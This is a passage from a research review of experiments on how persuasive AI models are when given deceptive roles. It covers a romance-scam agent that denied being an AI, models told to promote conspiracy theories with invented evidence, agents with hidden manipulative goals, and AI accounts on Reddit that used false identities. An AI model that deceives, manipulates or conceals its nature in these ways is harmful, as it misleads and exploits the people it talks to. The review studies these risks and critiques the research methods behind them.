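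These effects are far larger than those in the Gemini experiments, but the choice was also much easier to influence. The assistant searched for books that matched each person's request, so readers often gave up little by taking the sponsored one. The researchers also offered everyone $1 in place of their chosen book. Between 30% and 39% of people in each arm kept the book, and no two arms differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people would readily have given up a book they had been pressured into choosing. The selling assistants also changed which book people took without clearly making them more willing to pay for it. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three selling arms, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

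### Writing as a party supporter

A partisan role gives a model mainly an identity, whereas a salesperson role gives it mainly a goal. The partisan identity might persuade because people trust those who seem to share their values. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested this on 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person in a treatment arm read three short messages, one each on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. A control group read nothing.

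GPT-4 wrote most of the messages in late 2023. In some arms, researchers prompted it to adopt the language and beliefs of a committed Democrat or Republican and to argue for the assigned position even if that party would normally reject it. In others, it argued for the same positions at the same length without a role. Both prompts also instructed the model to pass as human, so neither kind of arm was fully honest.

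The next table shows how much more persuasive the role was when it matched the reader's own party, in points on a 100-point scale. Negative numbers mean it was less persuasive.

| Position argued | Compared with no role | Compared with the other party's role | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +2.55 | +4.26 | +6.69 |
| Elections are not rigged | −2.44 | −0.55 | −1.58 |
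| For deportations | +1.48 | +1.21 | +4.88 |
| Against deportations | −1.06 | −1.41 | −1.13 |
| For vaccine mandates | −0.34 | −0.34 | +1.15 |
| Against vaccine mandates | −0.33 | +3.69 | +5.94 |

The first column shows the instruction effect. The role helped with two positions and hurt or made no difference with the other four, and none of the six effects was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average effect across all six positions was almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to 1.5 points if the estimates for the two sides are independent. A large general benefit from this role is therefore unlikely.

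A message against vaccine mandates was 3.69 points more persuasive in the voice of the reader's own party than in the voice of the other party. But the own-party voice was no more persuasive than GPT-4 with no role, so the gap probably arose because the other party's voice put readers off.

The partisan role may also have been too subtle to affect readers. The prompt ruled out any open reference to party, and readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have represented partisans' beliefs poorly or stereotyped them. A chatbot that openly claimed to be a fellow Republican might have more influence on Republican readers, particularly if it could respond to their views in conversation.

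In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 chats with people about a political issue they have chosen. It plays a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agrees or disagrees with them. Comparing the two party roles when the stance is the same isolates the effect of party. Comparing agreement with disagreement isolates the effect of stance less cleanly, because the disagreement prompt is longer to keep the model from being too accommodating.

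The human experts in the first study were eight professional political consultants, all Democrats. GPT-4 in a matching role clearly beat them on the three positions associated with the political right, by 4.9 to 6.7 points, and was about equal to them on the other three. The consultants may simply have been worse at arguing for views they opposed, although their messages for both sides were similar in length. GPT-4 without a role also beat them, by 3.0 points when arguing for a proposition and 2.4 when arguing against one, so its advantage over the experts is not evidence that the role helped.

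### A week-long simulation of a romance scam

In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance with a stranger online, often over weeks or months, and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, many of them trafficking victims. The researchers then simulated the stage in which the fraudster builds trust.

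Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted with two partners for a week. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o to summarise the chats and take over during outages. Both partners followed a similar agenda, based on scammers' materials but limited to friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%.

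Those percentages correspond to 10 and 4 of the 22 volunteers. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many people installed both apps. If all 4 people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, then 6 people complied only with the agent and nobody complied only with the human. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split would be 10 to 4, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The researchers report that another 10 people enrolled but dropped out for reasons unrelated to the study.

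The human partners were also weak competition. They were recruited from a university and took part as one of their regular work duties after six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game and the agent a productivity tool, which some volunteers may simply have found more useful.

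The results on trust are somewhat firmer, because they don't depend on the apps. Volunteers trusted the agent more overall (p = 0.007), mainly because they felt a stronger emotional connection with it. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The agent could restart a conversation that had gone quiet, and several volunteers praised it as a good listener.

The experiment compares a human and an AI agent in the same role, that of the fraudster, so it doesn't measure the effect of instructing the agent to play it. To measure that, researchers would need a second group of volunteers to talk to the same agent, on the same schedule and with the same final request, but without the scammers' agenda. A third group could talk to an agent that followed the agenda but admitted to being an AI, which would show how much the results depended on the false identity.

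The agent sustained its role. A few volunteers suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent's prompt to three commercial models and asked each model five questions about whether it was an AI, 20 times per question. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. The deception would also be hard to detect by counting manipulative cues, since most of a romance scam is friendly conversation. Three commercial content filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues, and every flag was a false alarm about an innocent message.

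### Raising money with an ordinary instruction

A model can also outperform people at getting a request granted when it isn't playing a fraudster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a text chat with either the model or a canvasser, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject.

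The prompt asked the model to encourage donations with concrete facts about what the donations achieve. The paper does not say that the prompt gave the model a false identity, allowed it to invent evidence or required it to be truthful. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

People who talked to the model gave on average 21.3 pence more than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0). Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The model persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

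The model's effect was thus just over three times the canvassers'. In the romance-baiting study, participants installed the app about two and a half times as often with the agent as with the human partners. The outcomes are too different to compare directly, but a model can clearly outperform human persuaders by a wide margin without a fraudulent role, so such a gap is poor evidence that the role was responsible.

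Three related experiments on British policy questions help explain the gap. Models prompted to use facts moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The models wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to about the debaters' message length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). The romance-baiting agent wrote short messages and delayed its replies, so the amount it could write is less likely to explain its success, and its constant attention may have mattered more.

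Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the policy experiments, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This agrees with the earlier British evidence for the quantity hypothesis. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

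The donation experiment measures the combined effect of a model, a prompt and a conversation. It cannot isolate the effect of instructing the model to deceive, because no second group talked to the same model in a deceptive role, such as posing as a volunteer for the charity. The existing results could serve as the baseline for that comparison.

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the model or the canvassers on donations.

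## When the model refuses or only partly complies

A prompt can only affect people if the model acts on it. Suppose three models are told to argue for a false claim, and each raises belief in it by 3 points on average. The first argues as well as it can in every conversation but is unconvincing. The second argues for the claim in half of its conversations, raising belief by 12 points, and against it in the other half, lowering belief by 6. The third always argues for the claim but adds so many caveats that it persuades few people. Despite having the same average, the second model would be far more persuasive if someone found a way to make it comply every time.

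Telling these cases apart starts with the compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model tries to do what it was instructed to do. If c is the compliance rate, then

average shift = c × (shift when the model complies) + (1 − c) × (shift when it does not)

For the second model, this is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−6) = 3.

### Four models with the same prompts

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues shows how much compliance can vary. They randomly assigned 1,272 Americans to one of four models, each with its developer's default safety settings. The conversations followed the design of the first two conspiracy experiments, including the permission to invent evidence. An automated judge assessed whether the model's first substantive reply argued for its assigned side. The table gives the results for the arm in which the model was instructed to promote the conspiracy theory.

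| Model | Compliance rate | Change in belief (95% interval) | Share of claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 3.6% |

The Gemini row combines results from two versions because Google upgraded the model to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the experiment. When prompted to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3, so none of the three was consistently better at arguing for the truth.

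GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where its prompt told it to argue in favour, and openly refused in another 15.6%. Most people in that group therefore heard a debunking, which explains why their belief fell. The result is little evidence of how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it complied. If the eight groups were about equal in size, it complied in only about 34 conversations, too few for a precise estimate.

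Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and changed belief the most. Gemini probably trailed Claude partly because it complied less often. If Gemini's non-compliant conversations lowered belief by about 14 points, its compliant ones must have raised belief by about 20. Even so, Gemini's much larger share of false claims gave it no visible advantage.

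Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. The prompt to promote the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was significant. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation, but participants didn't publish these posts.

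Costello and colleagues report that debunking influenced posting about three times as much as promotion did when the models complied, and 28 times as much in the full sample. The larger ratio mostly reflects GPT-5.2's behaviour. The changes in favourable posts show how this happens. Their average across the four models is

(8.8 + 8.5 + 4.1 − 20.8) / 4 ≈ 0.2 points

because GPT-5.2 almost cancels out the other three, and dividing by a number so close to zero produces an enormous ratio. Without GPT-5.2 the average is 7.1 points, a little under a third of the change that debunking produced.

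### Separating refusal from weak persuasion

For the third experiment, which added the truth constraint, Costello and colleagues' later analysis puts the rise in belief from promoting a theory at 4.55 points, slightly less than the 4.8 they first reported. The model complied in 85.2% of these conversations. In the other 14.8%, about 60 conversations, it often argued the other side, and belief fell by 14.4 points. If x is the shift in the compliant conversations, then

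4.55 = 0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4)

x = (4.55 + 2.13) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

The constrained model raised belief by an estimated 7.8 points when it did argue for the theory. The estimate of −14.4 has a wide interval, from −21.0 to −7.85, and using its two ends puts the increase between 6.7 and 9.0 points. The researchers also found that compliant conversations under the constraint retained 64% of the unconstrained model's 11.9-point effect, or about 7.6 points, which is close to the calculated 7.8.

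Dividing the average shift by the compliance rate estimates the shift when the model complies only if belief does not change when it fails to comply. That assumption is wrong if the model argues for the other side. The calculation gives 4.55 / 0.852 ≈ 5.3 points, but for GPT-5.2 it gives −14.0 / 0.214 ≈ −65, which would mean that the model's attempts to promote conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by 65 points.

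The constraint reduced the average effect by about 7.4 points, from 11.9 to 4.55. By the same calculation, weaker persuasion in the compliant conversations accounts for roughly 4.1 of those points (11.9 − 7.8), and the conversations where the model did not comply account for the other 3.3. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, but by this estimate non-compliance explains slightly less than half.

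### Why dropping the refusals can bias the result

If researchers discard the non-compliant conversations, the ones that remain may no longer be comparable across arms. The model complies or refuses after people have been randomised, and whether it complies may depend on the theory being discussed.

In a hypothetical experiment, each arm has 100 people whose theories have some real evidence behind them and 100 whose theories are outlandish. When the model argues for a theory, belief rises by 12 points if the theory has some evidence and by 4 if it is outlandish. The truth constraint makes the model decline to argue for half of the outlandish theories and has no other effect.

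| | Compliant conversations, theories with some evidence | Compliant conversations, outlandish theories | Average shift when compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 100 | 100 | 8.0 |
| With the constraint | 100 | 50 | 9.3 |

The constraint appears to make the model 1.3 points more persuasive only because it removed some of the hardest cases. If the model had declined the theories that people accept most readily, the constraint would appear to make it less persuasive. The estimate of 7.8 points has the same weakness, since it covers only the theories that GPT-4o agreed to support with accurate claims.

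Costello and colleagues reduced this bias by estimating how the model would have responded to the opposite prompt, then comparing the compliant promoting conversations with debunking conversations in which the model would have promoted the theory if asked. Among the 740 of 818 participants who remained, promotion was 3.1 points less effective than debunking (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1), compared with about 6.4 points in the full sample. Truth therefore still seems to have had an advantage under the constraint when the model complied, but the interval almost reaches zero and the comparison was exploratory.

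Keeping everyone in the arm to which they were assigned avoids the problem. The resulting estimate is the effect of giving a particular prompt to a particular model, including any refusals. This is the right figure for predicting the effect of a deployed chatbot, but it can greatly understate what the model could do if it complied.

### Testing attempts without human participants

Some subjects are too dangerous for a trial with people. FAR.AI, which had removed GPT-4o's safeguards for the first conspiracy experiment, developed the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) to test whether a model will even try to persuade someone on such subjects. In APE, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), the model being tested talks to a second model that plays a person who disagrees. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and a fourth checks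 for refusals, so a message can count as an attempt, a refusal or neither.

In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) test models on 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to abducting people for ransom. The researchers do not measure whether the simulated person changes its mind. They argue that simulated people are a poor guide to real beliefs, and that even an attempt that usually fails could influence someone vulnerable.

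In a sample chosen to include difficult cases, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, and on 77% of those about clearly harmful acts. Replacing the judge with each of four other models changed GPT-4o's measured attempt rate on clearly harmful acts only moderately, from 64% to between 56% and 65%.

In the 2025 tests, every model argued for the harmless facts and opinions, but they differed widely on clearly harmful acts. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person in 59 of 100 cases, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30%. Others, including o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost always refused on subjects such as human trafficking and torture. Qwen3-32B often neither refused nor persuaded. In one conversation about exploiting minors, it discussed how the police catch offenders. A researcher looking only for refusals would have missed this.

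After FAR.AI disclosed its findings, Google started working on the problem, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at least 50 percentage points less often when asked to argue for extreme topics. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* also reports large reductions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The improvement did not last in Google's models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported a retest in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone to commit clearly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time. When the researchers removed the prompt's mention of research and its urgent plea to persuade, Gemini still tried in 75% of cases. Setting it to reason longer before answering reduced the rate from about 90% to 25%. A single compliance rate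 can therefore be misleading unless it is reported with the exact model version, prompt and settings.

### Refusing extreme topics but arguing for conspiracies

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always declined to persuade people toward clearly harmful acts, but they declined only 15% to 20% of the time when the topic was conspiracy theories or undermining human control. Some older models show the same contrast. The attempt rates below come from a March 2026 run of Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public reimplementation of the test.

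| Model | Conspiracy theories | Controversial issues | Undermining human control | Clearly harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 96% | 93% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 13% | 61% | 20% | 0% |

Developers probably train models most thoroughly to refuse requests involving violence and sexual abuse, which a model can often recognise from the subject alone. A harmful request to defend a conspiracy theory is harder to recognise because the model has to judge whether the theory is true. People also have legitimate reasons to ask for a one-sided argument, such as practising for a debate. Refusals of ordinary harmful requests vary by subject too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice.

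The form of the request also matters. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the clearly harmful acts, but in most cases it tried to persuade someone else to commit them. Its training seems to have covered requests to help commit a crime better than requests to persuade another person to commit one. However, o4-mini usually declined both extreme topics and conspiracy theories.

GPT-5.1 argued for most conspiracy theories in FAR.AI's test, while GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% of conversations with real people. This may be because OpenAI changed how it trained the newer model. But the prompt used with real people also explicitly allowed GPT-5.2 to invent evidence, which may have made it less likely to comply. If so, GPT-5.2 might comply much more often with a prompt that simply asked for a persuasive argument. Running it with both prompts on the same theories would test this.

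### Softened attempts

A judge that answers only yes or no will count a half-hearted argument as full compliance. Kowal and colleagues tried to measure the strength of attempts by telling models to persuade at different intensities and having the judge rate the results. With GPT-4o, the rating matched the instruction 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three, and 2% with a hundred. The judge may have been unable to detect the differences, or the model may not have produced them. Either way, such a judge's numerical ratings would be a poor way to identify a softened attempt.

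Descriptive categories may work better. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes full compliance from partial compliance, in which the model omits or softens some of what it was asked for. It also includes compliance with disavowal, in which the model produces the content but labels it as satire or as an example of what not to do. This category would cover a persuasive case for a conspiracy theory that ends by calling the theory false. A judge that checks only whether the model attempted to persuade might count that response as compliant, although the ending could undo much of its effect.

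Researchers can also check whether the model carried out the specific instruction they are testing. A model complies with an instruction to fabricate only if it invents evidence. A judge that checked only whether the model tried to persuade would have rated the Llama model in the British experiments as compliant, although the instruction to fabricate hardly changed its accuracy. To help distinguish a softened attempt from a lack of skill, researchers can count the claims, caveats and concessions in the model's arguments and compare them with those in its arguments for a harmless position.

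Compliance can also change during a conversation. In ten-round APE conversations, persuasion attempts were common at the start and became less frequent as the models drifted onto other subjects or began flattering the simulated person. Costello and colleagues judged compliance from the first substantive reply, so a model that argued well at first and then gave up would still count as compliant.

### Newer models

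Evidence on models released since about mid-2026 comes mainly from tests with simulated listeners. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In one test, each model wrote 1,320 paragraphs of misleading evidence for false answers to factual questions, and the researchers checked whether GPT-4.1-mini then gave the false answer.

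Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the time in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Both kinds of response reduced the scores, and the models that declined most tended to score lowest (a rank correlation of −0.81). GPT-5.6 Sol's low overall score came mainly from its corrections. When it did support the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The 91% figure could overstate its ability, because it may have supported the false answers that were easiest to defend.

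Willingness also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models in four of the five reliable tests of honest persuasion, and among the bottom two in all three reliable tests of manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared six models in simulated tasks such as selling products and sorting email. In one task, the model received a hidden instruction to keep certain messages from the user. The Claude model almost never withheld them, even with explicit permission, although its rate of manipulation in the sales and debate tasks was about average. The average correlation between the models' rankings on the first five tasks was only 0.055. Rankings of six models are very noisy, but these results give no reason to expect a model's compliance in one task to predict its compliance in another.

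How researchers score a refusal can therefore change which model appears most persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted tests from seven academic studies, five of which did not mention refusals. In their main results, they scored a refusal as zero, as if the model had tried and had no effect. When they excluded refused and empty attempts instead, the average correlation between the eight reliable tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Zero is a reasonable score for a flat refusal, but a model that argues for the other side can have an effect well below zero, as GPT-5.2 did when it lowered belief by 14 points.

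## How far the results carry beyond the experiment

Even when a model complies fully, the participants in a trial are in an unusual position. Researchers pay them to listen for about ten minutes and question them straight afterwards. In everyday life, people can ignore a chatbot, look up its claims or forget the conversation within days. Some of these differences affect every arm of a trial alike, so they can inflate the persuasion effect while leaving the instruction effect almost unchanged. Others may change how much deception or manipulation adds to a model's persuasiveness.

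### How long the changes last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month and found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on beliefs remained for one set of conversations and 42% for the other. The immediate effect was about 10 points, so roughly 4 points remained, which is a lot for a chat that lasted nine minutes on average.

These conversations used ordinary persuasion prompts, and the effect of an instruction to deceive or manipulate might fade at a different rate. People frightened by a chatbot may calm down, and those who repeat an invented statistic to a friend may learn that it is false. But people may also remember a striking falsehood long after they forget where they heard it. Follow-ups can't easily settle this. Researchers who plant a false belief have a duty to correct it at the end of the session, as Costello and colleagues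 did with their second conversation, so a survey a month later would mainly measure how well the correction had worked.

The samples would also have to be much larger. Suppose an instruction adds 2 points at first and 40% of that, or 0.8 points, remains after a month. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting the remaining effect would take about 15,300 people per arm (15.7 × 625 / 0.64), compared with 2,450 for the original 2 points.

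A month is also fairly short. The experiment that raised money for Save the Children, which used an ordinary prompt too, no longer had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

### Answering to please the researchers

Participants who guess what a study is testing may give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect and have worried about it since the 1960s. Persuasion trials seem especially vulnerable because participants rate a claim, hear an argument for it and then rate the claim again, which makes the purpose easy to guess.

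But guessing the purpose does not necessarily change people's answers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. A field experiment on political influencers, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), found something similar. 73% of respondents named the influencers' effect on political attitudes when asked about the study's aims. The researchers also used voting records to identify the 28% of participants who claimed to have voted but had not. These people were evidently willing to give a false answer that made them look respectable, yet the influencers had almost the same effect on them as on everyone else.

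Participants do not always notice the influence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a debate about social media. Most participants did not notice the slant, and most thought the study was about their own views or how they used the assistant. These findings are less reassuring about a chatbot that openly argues for a position.

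Anthropic's check with indisputable facts could miss a demand effect on contested topics. Participants may say they changed their minds about AI companions in order to seem open-minded, but not do the same about the freezing point of water because they would seem gullible. Real donations are better evidence, since pleasing the researchers costs the participant money. The one-month follow-up also helps, although some participants may have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent.

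Demand effects are less of a problem for estimating the instruction effect than for estimating the persuasion effect. If participants in both arms are equally eager to please, the resulting bias cancels out, as drift does. Demand effects would bias the estimate of the instruction effect only if the instruction made the model's aim more or less obvious.

### Winning people's attention

In his September 2026 article, Simon argues that persuading someone is the "easy" part. The best evidence of AI persuasion comes from people whom researchers pay to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign first has to get the public's attention. Changing a view someone already holds is even harder.

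Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A saving of 25% to 52% would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the almost negligible cost of generating the text might suggest.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe people's attention as a critical bottleneck, and say that long, fact-filled conversations may be both the most persuasive and the hardest to sustain outside a survey. Their participants could collect their fee after two turns but continued for seven on average, so people may find these conversations more engaging than Simon's argument implies. But the participants had already set time aside for a paid study, and the experiment does not show how many people would start such a conversation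 unprompted.

The argument applies best to political campaigns. It applies less well to shopping assistants and companion apps, because someone who asks for a book or for comfort is already paying attention, and whoever writes the system prompt doesn't have to win it.

Paying participants may also hide one of the main benefits of deception. A romance fraudster uses a false identity partly to get a stranger to reply at all. If a trial pays everyone to read the model's messages, such a lie can't attract more readers, and the researchers may conclude that a deceptive role adds little when, outside the trial, it could greatly increase the number of people who listen.

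### People who receive a warning

Most participants in these trials do not know that the chatbot is trying to manipulate them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an October 2026 study, tested what happens when participants find out partway through. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

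About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that it could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure it had used. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive.

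| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 250 | 238 |
| Average belief before the chat | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Average shift towards the agent's goal | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the agent's good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |

After allowing for differences between topics, the warnings reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is a large effect, especially since the agent had sent three replies before the first warning. Participants could resist the agent without confronting it. Only 4.6% of the warned group's messages challenged its motives, and 40.5% offered no resistance.

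The researchers describe the result as a 78% reduction, but that percentage is less reliable than the difference in points. Participants chose from the topics on which their initial belief and confidence were lowest. Some of those ratings would have been low by chance and would probably have risen the second time even without a conversation. If this drift were 3 points in both groups, the agent's influence would have fallen from 12.3 points to 0.3, a 98% reduction, but the difference between the groups would still be 12 points.

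Part of that difference may be a demand effect, since people who have read repeated warnings about manipulation may not want to admit that it worked on them. The warned group was also only somewhat less inclined to follow the advice, while its opinion of the agent's ethics and intentions changed more.

The experiment had no arm with an honest agent, so it cannot show whether warnings help people tell good advice from bad or just make them distrust everything a chatbot says. A company also could not easily offer this protection today, because the warnings came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely agreed with two human annotators' labels (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

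Less detailed warnings may be less effective. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labelling the sponsored books made no significant difference to how often people chose them. A general notice that a chatbot may be biased is probably closer to that label than to an explanation of each tactic as it appears.

### Replacing people with simulations

Some experiments are too dangerous to run on people. Akbulut and colleagues write that it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, and Anthropic ruled out testing AI-generated disinformation campaigns on the public for the same reason. Researchers can use simulated listeners, like those in FAR.AI's tests, to study how a model would encourage violence without exposing anyone to its arguments. Simulations are also cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.

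They are a poor guide to whether people would be persuaded. Anthropic tried to have models judge the persuasiveness of arguments in its 2024 study, but their scores did not correlate well with human ratings. It suggested three reasons:

- Models may favour arguments that they wrote themselves.
- They may agree too readily with whatever they read.
- They may not understand social situations well enough to judge what would persuade a person.

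Excessive agreement makes the effect of an instruction especially hard to measure. If a simulated listener gives in to almost any argument, the ordinary and deceptive prompts will both succeed nearly every time, and the difference between them will disappear. Models have improved a great deal since early 2024 and may now imitate people better, but researchers can confirm this only by comparing simulated results with human ones.

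Simulations seem more useful for studying what the model attempts, though they can be misleading there too. Gemini's cue rate was more than twice as high with simulated people as with real ones, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people interact with the model. For example, a simulated person might keep raising objections that invite pressure when a real person would type a few words and move on.

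The instruction's proportional effect was much more stable. The instruction multiplied the cue rate by 2.9 with simulated people and by 3.4 with real ones. If that pattern held for other models and subjects, a simulation could show which prompts lead to more manipulation, even though it would exaggerate how much a real user would see.

### Deceiving participants responsibly

A trial with real people usually has to deceive them at least a little, because it can't test the effect of a hidden goal on someone who knows the goal from the start. Researchers limit the harm by getting consent, submitting the design to an ethics board, keeping the stakes low and explaining the deception afterwards.

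These safeguards also make the trials less realistic. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy task, people could donate a bonus of only $3, £3 or ₹180, depending on the country. People deciding what to do with their savings might think more carefully than people deciding what to do with £3, and so be harder to manipulate. But they might also be more anxious, and so more easily swayed by appeals to fear. An experiment with such small stakes can't show which is more likely.

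The same researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window, so that nobody would discover that the campaign groups did not exist. This also stopped people from checking the model's claims, which is one of their main defences in ordinary life. The restriction probably made the model more persuasive, and the effect may have been larger in arms where the model invented evidence than in arms where it did not.

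A debriefing is supposed to undo the deception. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and written instructions, then used a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. The study of warnings debriefed people in two stages, which made it possible to measure some of the debriefing's effects. After both the warned and unwarned groups had learned the agent's hidden goal, the unwarned group rated its advice less favourably than before. Their ratings were still higher than the warned group's, so the debriefing had apparently not fully undone the deception.

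Debriefing can have drawbacks of its own. In both groups, participants' trust in AI assistants in general fell on nearly every measure between the start and end of that study. Whether this harmed them depends on how much trust is justified.

### The Reddit experiment

In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich avoided most of these problems of realism by not telling people they were taking part. They worked in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply convincing can award its writer a "delta".

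Over about four months, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. Nobody had paid the users to read the comments, and the accounts competed with human commenters for attention.

The forum's moderators listed some of the identities the accounts had adopted in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). These included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A second language model read users' posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the replies could appeal to them personally. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the prompt for this profiling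 falsely stated that the users had consented.

Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers claimed, in a draft of their results, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Even if that figure is correct, it does not measure the effect of the false identities. The comments were written by a fluent model and used personal profiling, and some included an invented life story. The average human commenter may also have put in much less effort. To isolate the effect of the lies, researchers would need to have the same model reply to similar posts without lying.

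The researchers argued that the forum's users had asked to have their views challenged, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes two critics of this defence. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people without their consent was low-risk. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not.

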